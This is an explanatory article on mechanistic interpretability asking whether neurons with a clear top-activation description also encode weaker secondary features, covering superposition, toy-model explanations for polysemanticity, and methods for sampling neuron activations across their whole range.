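# Hidden secondary features in neurons: does an interpretable neuron show everything it encodes?

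## Neurons, features and what it means for a neuron to hide one

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are made of a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Each MLP computes a long list of intermediate numbers, called neurons. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, have often interpreted these neurons one at a time. They run a lot of text through the model, collect the snippets on which a neuron's value is highest (its top examples), and look for what the snippets share. Some neurons have an obvious pattern, such as one that is high on French text or one that is high on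 the words "left" and "right".

This kind of inspection covers only a neuron's strongest activations. The French neuron may also activate more weakly on something unrelated to French, and snippets chosen for the highest values will not show it. The question took its present form in June 2022, when Elhage, Hume and colleagues (*Softmax Linear Units*) studied a model with a modified activation function and reported that many weak activations of a "left" and "right" neuron did not fit that description. They suspected that the small activations hid further features.

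### The MLP layer, plain and gated

Between its layers a transformer carries one vector per token, the residual stream. Each MLP takes this vector as input (after a rescaling step, omitted here) and adds its own output back to it. Write $x$ for the input. In the original transformer design, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set it out in their survey of the field, the MLP computes

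$$h = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad y = W_{\text{out}}\,h + b_{\text{out}}.$$

The first matrix turns $x$ into a longer vector. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ then acts on each coordinate separately; the classic choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The second matrix brings the result back to the size of the residual stream. A neuron is one coordinate of $h$, so the number to look at is the one after the nonlinearity, and its value on a given token is the neuron's activation. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of models trained on protein sequences, uses the same definition and writes the layer's output as a sum over neurons. Leaving out the constant $b_{\text{out}}$,

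$$y = \sum_i h_i\, w_{\text{out}}^{(i)}.$$

A neuron has input weights, which determine when it activates, and one output vector, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. An activation of 0.1 adds a tenth of what an activation of 1.0 adds, in the same direction. A second feature that weakly activates the French neuron therefore has the same kind of effect on the rest of the model, through that neuron, as a weak French signal.

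Most recent open models, including the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, use a gated MLP instead, a design that goes back to Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). Here each neuron has two input vectors. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write the activation of a single neuron as

$$h_i = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x), \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

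Gemma replaces Swish with GELU, a function of similar shape. The neuron is the product of the two factors, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. If the gate term is 4 and the second term is 2, Swish(4) is about 3.93 and the activation is about 7.9. If the second term is −2 instead, the activation is about −7.9, which is just as strong, but the neuron now subtracts its output vector from the stream. Swish also dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, so a gate term of −1 and a second term of −2 give a small positive activation of about 0.5, even though the input points away from both of the neuron's input vectors.

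A gated neuron can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, and the two signs can represent different features. When the gate term $g$ is large, Swish($g$) is close to $g$, so the activation is close to the product of $g$ and the other term $u$. Since $gu = \tfrac14\left[(u+g)^2-(u-g)^2\right]$, strongly positive activations correspond to the direction $w_{\text{in}}+w_{\text{gate}}$ and strongly negative ones to $w_{\text{in}}-w_{\text{gate}}$. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, point out that these two directions are roughly perpendicular, and they count every gated neuron as two features, one for each sign. Someone who looks only at such a neuron's highest positive activations therefore misses its strongly negative ones as well as its weak ones.

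### Why single neurons are worth reading

A single coordinate of a long vector does not necessarily mean anything, and the standard argument is that a coordinate of the residual stream should not. Every component takes its input from the stream, and adds its output to it, through a matrix. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting those matrices to compensate changes the number in every coordinate but leaves the model computing exactly the same function. Researchers therefore say that the stream has no privileged basis, meaning that no set of axes is special.

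The hidden layer of an MLP lacks this freedom because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. If two neurons have the values (1, −1) before ReLU, ReLU gives (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The results differ, so rotating the layer changes the function it computes, and its axes matter. Such axes form a privileged basis, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) typically reserves the word "neuron" for coordinates in one. Aligning features with the axes also has some benefit for the model, because when a property of the text has a neuron to itself, ReLU can cut off its faint, noisy values without disturbing anything else. Even so, features often fail to align with the axes.

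Recent evidence suggests that the axes matter in practice. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for small sets of units in Llama 3.1 8B that account for its choice between singular and plural verbs. The sets were about a hundred times smaller when the units came from the hidden activations $h$ than when they came from the MLP's output $y$, even though $y$ is a linear function of $h$. They attribute the difference to the privileged basis. With a better method for scoring each unit's contribution, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost completely. This makes neurons good units for describing this behaviour, but it doesn't show that each of the 200 has a single meaning.

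The contrast with the residual stream is less clear than the theory suggests. In trained transformers, a few stream coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found 20 to 60 such outliers among the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model. After making a model's rescaling step insensitive to rotation, they rotated the trained model at random. Its accuracy barely changed, so the function it computed did not depend on those axes. They tentatively attributed the outliers to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales the update to each weight separately. A later post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation: the effect disappeared in a small model trained with plain gradient descent. A stream coordinate with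 very large values is therefore probably a by-product of training, and there is no reason to expect it to have a simple description.

### Features, polysemanticity and superposition

"Feature" is a loosely defined term in this field. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions. The first is any function of the input, but this would count "cat plus car" as a feature. The second is any property that people understand, which would exclude properties that a model uses but people have no concept for. The third is any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They had the third in mind when writing, though they grant that it is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition. A feature's activation must predict the presence of a concept, and changing the activation must change the behaviour that goes with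 the concept. For most purposes, a feature can be defined as a property of the input that the model represents.

The usual assumption is that the model represents it as a direction. If feature $j$ is present with strength $f_j$ and has direction $v_j$, the hidden activations are roughly the sum

$$h \approx \sum_j f_j\, v_j.$$

The $i$-th entry of $v_j$ is the amount by which feature $j$ moves neuron $i$. If $v_j$ has a single nonzero entry, the feature moves only one neuron. If it has one large entry and many small ones, the feature moves one neuron a lot and many others a little, and those others may already have clear descriptions.

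A neuron that responds to one feature is monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. A standard example of a polysemantic neuron, from image models, responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. One explanation for this observation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. This is possible because the number of almost perpendicular directions in a space of $n$ dimensions grows exponentially with $n$, even though only $n$ directions can be exactly perpendicular. The drawback is interference, the unwanted effect of one feature on the reading of another. In one of Elhage and colleagues' toy models, five features settled into two dimensions as the corners of a pentagon. There, a feature at full strength produces a false reading of about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) along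 the direction of each neighbour. If the features are rare, two of them seldom occur together, so the error is tolerable.

The existence of polysemantic neurons does not prove superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, with directions (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). Both neurons are polysemantic because each responds to both features. Yet there are no more features than neurons, and the strength of each feature can be recovered exactly from the activations $h_1$ and $h_2$. The first feature's strength is $(h_1 - 0.5\,h_2)/0.75$. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature, and they still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. It is also possible that an apparently polysemantic neuron responds to a single property that nobody has recognised yet.

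In the two-neuron case, changing the axes is enough to recover the features. Under superposition, no choice of axes gives every feature its own, so researchers use tools such as the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.

### Primary and secondary features

Here, a neuron counts as interpretable if its strongest activations fit one short description. The feature that explains those activations is its primary feature, and any other feature that affects the neuron more weakly is a secondary feature. If a neuron that activates most strongly on French text also activates a little on chemical formulas, French is primary and the formulas are secondary. The formulas are hidden only because examples are ranked by activation and some French text always ranks higher. "Interpretable" is therefore a weaker term than "monosemantic".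 Elhage and colleagues later added a caveat to *Softmax Linear Units* that top examples show only whether a neuron is monosemantic when it activates strongly.

How far a neuron is from having one feature can be put as a number. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, switch on one feature at a time at unit strength, record the neuron's response to each, and divide the largest response by the sum of them all:

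$$r = \frac{\max(a_1, \dots, a_N)}{[a_1]_+ + \dots + [a_N]_+ + \varepsilon}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of features, $a_j$ is the neuron's activation when only feature $j$ is on, and $[a_j]_+$ is $a_j$ with negative values set to zero. The constant $\varepsilon$ ($10^{-10}$) prevents division by zero when a neuron never activates. Some invented cases show how the ratio behaves.

| Responses of the neuron | Ratio |
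|---|---|
| 1.0 to one feature, nothing else | 1.00 |
| 1.0 to one feature, 0.1 to a second | 1.0 / 1.1 ≈ 0.91 |
| 1.0 to one feature, 0.1 to each of ten others | 1.0 / 2.0 = 0.50 |
| 1.0 to each of two features | 1.0 / 2.0 = 0.50 |
| 1.0 to one feature, −0.9 to a second | 1.00 |

Ten faint secondary features lower the ratio as much as a single one that matches the main feature in strength, but someone reading top examples would see only one feature in the first neuron and two in the second. The last row matters for gated neurons. The ratio ignores negative responses, so it needs a separate calculation for each sign. It also weights every feature equally, however common it is. If chemical formulas were a hundred times more frequent than French in a body of text, most of the tokens in it that activate the French neuron would be formulas, but the ratio would still be 0.91.

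Jermyn and colleagues call a neuron monosemantic when its ratio is above 0.999, so all its secondary responses together must stay below about a thousandth of the primary one. They acknowledge that the cutoff is arbitrary. The larger obstacle to using the ratio elsewhere is that it requires a complete list of features. They had one because they generated the 512 features of their toy data. Nobody has such a list for a language model, so there the ratio is mainly a precise definition of what one would like to measure.

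### What resembles a secondary feature

Weak activations that do not look like the top examples are the natural place to search for a second feature, but some of them have another explanation. The most common is probably a graded response, where a neuron fires more strongly the better its input matches a template. The French neuron might reach 1.0 in the middle of a French paragraph and 0.3 on "déjà vu" in an English sentence, because the second input is less French, without encoding a second feature. Activations of 0.3 on chemical formulas could not be explained this way, because chemical formulas are not a weaker form of French.

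A neuron may also respond to several aspects of one concept. *Softmax Linear Units* gives the example of a grocery-store neuron that responds both to the sign outside the shop and to the rows of goods inside. The two images look different but belong to one idea, so the neuron is multi-faceted without being polysemantic. "Left" and "right" are a similar case, since one description covers both words. How unrelated two things must be to count as two features is a matter of judgement, and the definitions above can give different answers. *Softmax Linear Units* also describes a neuron for hexadecimal digits in a small model that apparently split, in larger models, into neurons for particular digits. Under the large-network definition, the small model's neuron already had several features, although a human reader would have counted only one.

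Co-occurrence is harder to spot. French text mentions Paris more often than English text does, so the activation of a French neuron helps to predict whether "Paris" is nearby, even if the word itself has no effect on the neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski found something similar with 1,500 two-word phrases. Simple classifiers that used neuron activations detected the phrases with an average score of 0.988, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet in the text that activated the selected neuron most strongly, the neuron was firing on the phrase itself in close to 0% of cases. For features from transcoders, relatives of SAEs that learn to imitate an MLP layer, the figure was 75.6%. The neurons were presumably responding to something that accompanies the phrases.

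Their check is less conclusive than it seems, at least for secondary features. The strongest context shows a neuron's primary feature. A phrase that only weakly activates the neuron would also be missing from that context, so a figure near zero could reflect either a weak real response or mere co-occurrence. To tell the two apart, one has to separate things that usually occur together, for instance by adding "Paris" to an English sentence or removing it from a French one, and check whether the activation changes.

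## Why a neuron with one clear feature picks up smaller ones

Suppose a check of this kind shows that the French neuron does respond a little to chemical formulas. Training changes a model's weights only to reduce its loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are. The small response therefore presumably either lowers the loss or raises it too little for training to remove the response. Researchers have described several ways this can happen. Most of the evidence comes from toy models, which are very small networks trained on artificial data with known features.

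### Superposition among features of unequal importance

A network with too few neurons for its features can leave some features out or let them share. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues studied this trade-off with a network that compresses a list of features into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover the list. Write $v_i$ for the direction of feature $i$, $I_i$ for its importance (how heavily errors on it count in the loss), and $b_i$ for a constant added before the output ReLU. If one feature at a time is present, at full strength, the loss is

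$$L = \sum_i I_i\left(1-\text{ReLU}(\|v_i\|^2+b_i)\right)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\text{ReLU}(v_j\cdot v_i+b_j)^2.$$

The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second sum is the error from interference. The ReLU removes part of this error because it sets the false reading to zero when $v_j\cdot v_i+b_j$ is negative. A slightly negative $b_j$ also removes false readings from small positive overlaps. The remaining interference comes mostly from inputs with several features at once.

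That network only stores features. To study neurons that have to compute something, Elhage and colleagues trained another network to output the absolute value of every input:

$$h=\text{ReLU}(W_1x), \qquad y=\text{ReLU}(W_2h+b).$$

Since $|x|=\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x)$, a feature that shares nothing needs two neurons, one for each sign. The network had 40 neurons for 100 features, so only 20 features could have neurons to themselves. Each feature was 0.8 times as important as the one before it, which means that the other 80 together carried only about 1.2% of the total importance. A feature was zero on most inputs and otherwise took a random value between −1 and 1. The neurons changed as the features became rarer:

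| Probability that a feature is present | Neurons after training |
|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.3 | All monosemantic |
| 0.1 | A few slightly polysemantic |
| 0.03 | A small number highly polysemantic, with features of low importance |
| 0.01 | More polysemantic neurons |
| 0.003 | Polysemantic neurons respond to still more features |
| 0.001 | All highly polysemantic |

When each feature has a probability of 0.01, an input contains one feature on average, and two particular features occur together in only one input out of 10,000. Sharing a neuron then causes little error, but the most important features still tend to have their own neurons.

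Between these extremes, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. Elhage and colleagues called these features "primary" and "secondary", and noted that researchers had already seen something similar in language models. This pattern is the closest match to the French neuron in the toy experiments, though the evidence for it comes from inspecting weight plots.

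One network was simple enough for them to trace how unequal sharing worked. A neuron in it took input from two features, $a$ and $b$, with weights such as 2 and −½, and had output weights of ½ and 2:

- When $a=1$ and $b=0$, the activation is 2. The neuron adds 1 to the output for $|a|$, which is correct, and 4 to the output for $|b|$, which should be zero.
- When $a=0$ and $b=-1$, the activation is 0.5. The neuron adds 1 to the output for $|b|$, which is correct, and only 0.25 to the output for $|a|$.

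A second neuron corrects the large error. It strongly inhibits the output for $|b|$ when $a$ would otherwise raise it, and the output ReLU turns the negative result into zero. With equal weights (1 and −1 in, 1 and 1 out), each feature would cause a false reading of 1 in the other's output. The unequal weights put nearly all of the interference in the output for $|b|$, where a single neuron can cancel it. But $b$ may be lost when both features are present.

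In this example the secondary feature produces a quarter of the primary feature's activation but has its full effect on its own output, because the output weight is four times larger. A weak activation can therefore matter a good deal to the rest of the network. (In the model of *Softmax Linear Units*, a normalisation step after the activation function can also scale small activations back up.)

Differences in importance probably explain why some features have only small weights. When all features matter equally, a neuron can instead give similar weights to several of them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 equally important and equally common features. With squared error as the loss, the network computed half of the features perfectly and ignored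 the others. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more, it computed all 100 about equally well. Every neuron then helped compute 10 to 12 features. Its weights for those features averaged 0.34, with a standard deviation of 0.06, and its weights for the rest averaged −0.02. Such a neuron would have a ratio of roughly 0.1 on the measure of Jermyn and colleagues, and its top examples would be an obvious mixture of features.

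Oddly, squared error produced sharing in the absolute-value network but not in this one. One possible reason is that the absolute-value network had a ReLU on its output to remove negative interference, and this network did not. A transformer's MLP also adds its output to the residual stream without a final ReLU, although neurons in later layers can filter out some of the interference. The absolute-value result may therefore overstate how readily features share MLP neurons.

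An earlier version of the 50-neuron experiment, published by Braun and others in 2025, seemed to show computation in superposition under squared error, because the network did better than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a connection that bypassed the neurons and in effect mixed the inputs into the target values. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared, even in a network already trained with it.

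Theory supports the general pattern that important features stay separate while less important ones share dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a result from *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) about a simplified model that divides a limited number of dimensions among features. Features of intermediate importance receive a fraction of a dimension if their kurtosis, the average fourth power divided by the square of the average square, is above 3. Below 3, each feature gets a whole dimension or none. A feature that is present with probability $p$ and then uniform between −1 and 1 has a kurtosis of $1.8/p$, which is above 3 whenever the feature is present in fewer than 60% of inputs, and almost all features of text are far rarer than that.

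Much more sharing is possible in principle. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) gives a construction that detects every pair of features with far fewer neurons than pairs. Each neuron takes input from a random set of features and activates when at least two of them are present. To detect the pair A and B, the construction averages the activations of the neurons connected to both. But the proof has little bearing on layers of realistic size, because Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features the main term in the required width is about 25 billion neurons. It is also no evidence that training would find this solution.

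### A lower loss without superposition

A second feature can reduce the loss even when superposition is impossible. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a single neuron that is either on or off. The data contain four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one is present at a time, and each is followed by a different token. The loss is cross-entropy, which language models use in training. It is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. A fully confident correct prediction has a loss of zero, and an even guess among $k$ tokens has a loss of $\ln k$.

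If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac34\ln 3\approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. The polysemantic neuron achieves a lower loss even though the network has only one neuron and no overlapping directions.

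The same calculation works for any set of features the neuron might fire on. If it fires on a fraction $q$ of inputs, the lowest possible loss is

$$\ln 4 + q\ln q + (1-q)\ln(1-q),$$

which is smallest at $q=\tfrac12$. A lone neuron for a rare feature therefore gains from every further exclusive feature until it fires on half of all inputs. In a real layer, other neurons supply some of the missing information, so the gain is smaller and can vanish.

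Bricken and colleagues also tested the idea by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition because no feature can be spread over several neurons at once. Individual neurons were still polysemantic, and they concluded that changing the architecture of language models would not make them fully monosemantic.

The argument depends on the loss function. With squared error in place of cross-entropy, the two solutions have the same average loss. If the neuron fires only on A, the prediction is perfect a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is one third for each of three tokens, with a squared error of $(\tfrac23)^2+2(\tfrac13)^2=\tfrac23$, so the average error is 0.5. If the neuron fires on A and B, the prediction is always one half for each of two tokens, and the error is $2(\tfrac12)^2=0.5$. If errors on A's token are weighted more heavily than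 the others, the monosemantic neuron has the lower loss. Toy models trained with squared error, including most of those in this section, therefore leave out one pressure that acts on language models.

An on-or-off neuron responds equally to A and B, so the example does not yet produce a weak secondary feature. A neuron with graded activations could respond more strongly to A than to B. Suppose its activation $h$ is 2 on A, 1 on B and 0 on C and D. Let the model score A's token as $20h-20$, B's as $10h-5$ and the other two as 0. These scores are all linear in $h$, as they must be when they depend on a single neuron's output. At $h=2$, A's token leads B's by 20 to 15. At $h=1$, B's token scores 5 and the rest score 0. At $h=0$, the tokens for C and D tie for first place. A lead of 5 gives the top token a probability close to 1, so the loss falls to about 0.35, nearly all of it from the guess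 between C and D. The weaker activation now identifies B, which makes B a useful secondary feature. This calculation shows that such a solution exists, but whether training finds it in a language model is an open question.

### Accidents of initialisation

Training starts from random weights, and some features may share a neuron because of where those weights started. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) give this explanation in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* for the polysemantic neurons they found in layers with room for every feature. Their earlier post, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the process with a network that learns to reproduce $n$ features through $m$ hidden neurons. Only one feature is present at a time, and the loss penalizes the total size of the activations.

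The penalty pushes every nonzero weight towards zero with the same force. The benefit of representing a feature pushes its weights up in proportion to their size. Large weights therefore grow while small ones shrink, until each feature depends on a single neuron, usually the one that had the largest weight for it at the start. Two features have their largest starting weight on the same neuron with probability $1/m$. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features, so about $n^2/2m$ pairs share one.

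In half of these collisions, the two weights have the same sign, so the features interfere and at least one of the weights shrinks to zero. In the other half, the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the interference, and nothing in training separates the features. That leaves about $n^2/4m$ shared neurons. For 256 features, the formula gives 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256, and still 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments across this range agreed well with the formula. Eliminating accidental sharing by adding neurons would take roughly $n^2$ neurons for $n$ features.

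This is good evidence that accidents can produce shared neurons, but weaker evidence that they produce faint secondary features. In a later comment, Lecomte said that all the weights in these experiments had ended at 0 or close to 1 or −1, so the two features on a shared neuron were about equally strong, with opposite signs. The neurons could take negative values because the hidden layer had no ReLU. Ordinary ReLU neurons cannot take negative values, but gated neurons can, so in a gated neuron an accidental second feature might be as strong as the first but appear only among the negative activations.

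The penalty on activations also matters. It removes small weights, and few language models are trained with one. A reader of the post predicted that without the penalty, every neuron would have some weight for every feature. Lecomte and colleagues agreed, but replied that the axes in their network would then have no special meaning. An MLP layer has a privileged basis without any penalty, so small leftover weights could plausibly remain there as weak responses, but their experiment does not test this. The same reader suspected that sharing would largely disappear if features sometimes occurred together. Lecomte and colleagues accepted that the result depends on this, but thought that most pairs of unrelated features occur together very rarely.

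*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) also suggests that features can share a neuron even when there are enough neurons to go around. It reports signs of polysemantic neurons in networks with at least as many neurons as output features. The values a network starts training with can also matter a great deal. Jermyn and colleagues found that starting with negative biases (the constants added before the nonlinearity) made neurons about as monosemantic as the best activation penalty they tried, at a similar loss.

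### Features that occur together or exclude each other

So far the pairing of features on a neuron has been mostly arbitrary. In real text, some features often occur together and others almost never do. Both patterns are reasons for features to share a neuron.

Features that exclude each other are the simpler case, because they can't interfere by being present at the same time. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks on pairs of exclusive features with only two dimensions available, the networks gave the two features in each pair opposite directions. Each feature then produces a negative reading for its partner, which the output ReLU sets to zero. Two exclusive features could also both increase the same neuron's activation, if something else in the context shows which one is present. A neuron that responds to French and to chemical formulas would cause little confusion if other neurons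 already indicate a chemistry text.

When two features always appeared together, the networks kept them perpendicular if there was room. With less room, the networks placed them side by side, and with even less, merged them into one direction that represented their sum. In an experiment with three correlated pairs in two dimensions, no pair merged when features were present in less than about 5% of inputs, and all three merged when features were present in around 25% to 50% of inputs.

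Real text has richer correlations than these pairs. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in passages of Wikipedia. They found that interference between correlated words could help. "December" and "Christmas" had overlapping directions, so the presence of "December" raised the reading for "Christmas", which was often correct because the words tend to appear together. Related words formed clear clusters when the network had only 200 dimensions. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions but came back with weight decay, a training technique that penalises large weights. Giving correlated words overlapping directions lets a network reconstruct its input with smaller weights, which explains why weight decay brings the clusters back.

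The two sets of results mostly agree: correlated features overlap when space is short or large weights are costly, and otherwise tend to separate. (A related effect occurs inside SAEs, where *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) attributes merging to how often features co-occur rather than to correlation as such.)

Both sets of experiments used hidden layers without a nonlinearity, so they are about directions and not neurons. There is still a simple connection. The overlap between two directions is a sum over neurons,

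$$v_a\cdot v_b=\sum_i v_{a,i}\,v_{b,i}.$$

If the overlap is positive, at least one term is positive, so at least one neuron moves the same way for both features, and if it is negative, at least one neuron moves in opposite ways for the two. So if an MLP layer represents "December" and "Christmas" with overlapping directions, some neuron responds to both. Whether its response to one of them is small depends on how the overlap is spread across the neurons.

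### The size and frequency to expect

Several of these mechanisms may act on the same neuron, and according to Shi and colleagues nobody has measured how much each contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model. They do make different predictions:

| Mechanism | Size of the second response | Features likely to share |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition, unequal importance | Small if the second feature matters much less | Rare features, especially unimportant ones |
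| Superposition, equal importance | Similar to the first | Rare features of any kind |
| Gain in cross-entropy | Equal for an on-or-off neuron, possibly smaller for a graded one | Exclusive features, when the first is rare |
| Accident of initialisation | About equal, with opposite sign | Unrelated features that seldom meet |
| Co-occurrence | Larger for stronger correlations, usually with the same sign | Related features |
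| Exclusion | Often comparable, with opposite sign | Features that never meet |

Only superposition among features of unequal importance has directly produced neurons with a strong primary feature and weak secondary ones. Most neurons with two equally strong positive features would not count as interpretable.

The predictions about frequency are less firm. All features were equally common in the absolute-value experiment, so it links small weights to low importance but doesn't show whether a secondary feature should be rarer than the primary one. Some evidence comes from the pentagon of five features in two dimensions. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature rarer, its neighbours moved closer to it, and once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution no longer represented it. In a language model, a feature's contribution to the loss depends on how often it occurs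 and how much it helps each time, so a weak response could come from a rare feature that helps a lot or a common one that helps very little.

Retraining the model from different random weights can help separate the explanations. Accidental pairings should change, while pairings that follow from the statistics of the text should tend to recur. If a second feature shares a neuron with French in several independently trained models, the pairing is therefore unlikely to be an accident. A second feature that appears in only one model could still be useful to that model.

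## Reading a neuron across its whole activation range

Labelling a neuron from the text snippets that activate it most makes a secondary feature easy to overlook. A language model now often reads the snippets and writes the label, but the snippets are still chosen the same way. For example, *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a method for describing the learned features of SAEs, ranks stored snippets by maximum activation and keeps at most twelve.

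A neuron's top examples aren't enough to support a label. Barez and colleagues consider a neuron for the word "blue". Its activation should be high whenever the word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. Top examples show only that the highest activations fall on "blue". They don't show whether every "blue" activates the neuron, or what activates it at lower values.

### How top examples miss a common feature

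Suppose feature A is present on 0.1% of tokens and gives a neuron an activation of 5, while feature B is present on 2% of tokens and gives it an activation of 0.5. The two never occur together, and the neuron is otherwise at zero. A sample of a million tokens then looks like this:

| | Feature A | Feature B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active tokens | 1,000 | 20,000 | 95% |
| Sum of activations | 5,000 | 10,000 | 67% |
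| Sum of squared activations | 25,000 | 5,000 | 17% |
| Places in the top twenty | 20 | 0 | 0% |

A reader would have to read a thousand examples of A before reaching the first B. Yet B supplies two thirds of the total activation and one sixth of the summed squares. Since a neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream in proportion to its activation, two thirds of what this neuron adds over the whole sample comes from B. Collecting more text doesn't help, because a sample of ten million tokens would have 10,000 examples of A ahead of the first B.

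The usual check on a label can also miss B. A language model reads the label and predicts the neuron's activation on new text, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In this example, a label that mentions only A leads the model to predict zero everywhere else, yet the correlation on random tokens is 0.91. This is because correlation depends on squared deviations, and B contributes little to their total. Bricken and colleagues note that the best-known version of this test, by Bills and others (2023), used a mixture of top examples and random text. For a unit that is rarely active, such a mixture mostly tests whether the label distinguishes large activations from zero. If half the test tokens were examples of A and half were random, the incomplete label would have a correlation above 0.99.

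Real neurons behave in similar ways. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched the Pythia family of open language models for neurons that detect two-word phrases such as "prime factors". Many seemed almost perfect, but on a wider range of text they also activated for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. For one neuron in the smallest model, the researchers warn that the 20 examples that activate it most strongly would hide all of this variety. When they searched 10 billion tokens, the neuron activated on the same fragment of German words beginning "Schönhe" in 16 of the top 20 examples.

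Bricken and colleagues found the same problem by starting from a feature. They knew that the 512-neuron layer of their one-layer model represented Arabic script, because an SAE had found a direction for it. In that direction, a unit vector, 27 neurons had entries of at least 0.1 in absolute value. The three largest of these were negative, so they link Arabic with lower activations. But when the researchers searched every neuron's top 20 examples for Arabic, they found only one, for a single neuron.

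In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) made the best measurement of how much of a neuron's effect its top examples account for. They took an image classifier, ResNet-50, set each neuron (here, a channel averaged over the image) to zero in turn, and recorded how much the accuracy and loss changed on every image in a test set. They then added up the sizes of these changes, starting with the images that activated the neuron most.

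| Images included, from the highest activation down | Average share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

The top 15 images have about nine times the effect of 15 average ones, but they account for almost none of the total. One neuron's highest activations come from images of snow and skiing, and its lower ones from dog-like animals. Another responds to birds across its whole range, with different kinds of bird at different levels. The percentages may not hold for language models, where many neurons are near zero on most tokens and a small share of the text could account for more of the effect.

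### Sampling evenly and scoring each band

A better procedure draws examples from every level of activation:

1. Run several different kinds of text through the model, keep them separate, and record the neuron's activation on every token. For a gated neuron, treat positive and negative activations as two ranges.
2. Write down a description precise enough for another person to apply.
3. Divide the range from zero to the maximum into bands of equal width, and draw the same number of random snippets from each.
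4. Shuffle the snippets, hide their activations, and mark which ones fit the description. Then calculate the share that fits in each band.
5. Weight each band by its share of the total activation, to estimate how much of the neuron's activation the description covers.
6. Read the snippets that don't fit side by side, and look for something they have in common.

Dividing the example's range into eleven bands makes each band about 0.45 wide. All of B falls into the second band and all of A into the eleventh. Ten snippets from each band would include ten examples of B, which would make B easy to notice.

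Bands can also hold equal numbers of tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes this approach with learned features. A language model writes a description from up to ten top examples plus five from each quartile of the nonzero activations. A second model tests the description on different articles, with up to 50 active examples from across the quartiles and 50 inactive ones. Some tests use harder inactive examples, where a similar feature is active. Using separate models avoids a problem that Oikarinen and Weng point out, which is that a tester that makes the same mistake as the describer will give too high a score.

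Quartiles suit common, weak features and equal-width bands suit rare, fairly strong ones, so it is worth using both. In the example, the lowest three quartiles contain only B, and the top one contains 4,250 examples of B and 1,000 of A, so a quartile sample would be mostly B. Suppose a third feature, C, gives an activation of 3 on ten of the million tokens. C would be the only feature in the seventh equal-width band, but five draws from the top quartile would have only a 1% chance of including it.

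A third option is to derive the boundaries from the data. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) uses a clustering algorithm to group the activations of a neuron in an image model, then describes each group separately. The researcher still has to choose the number of groups.

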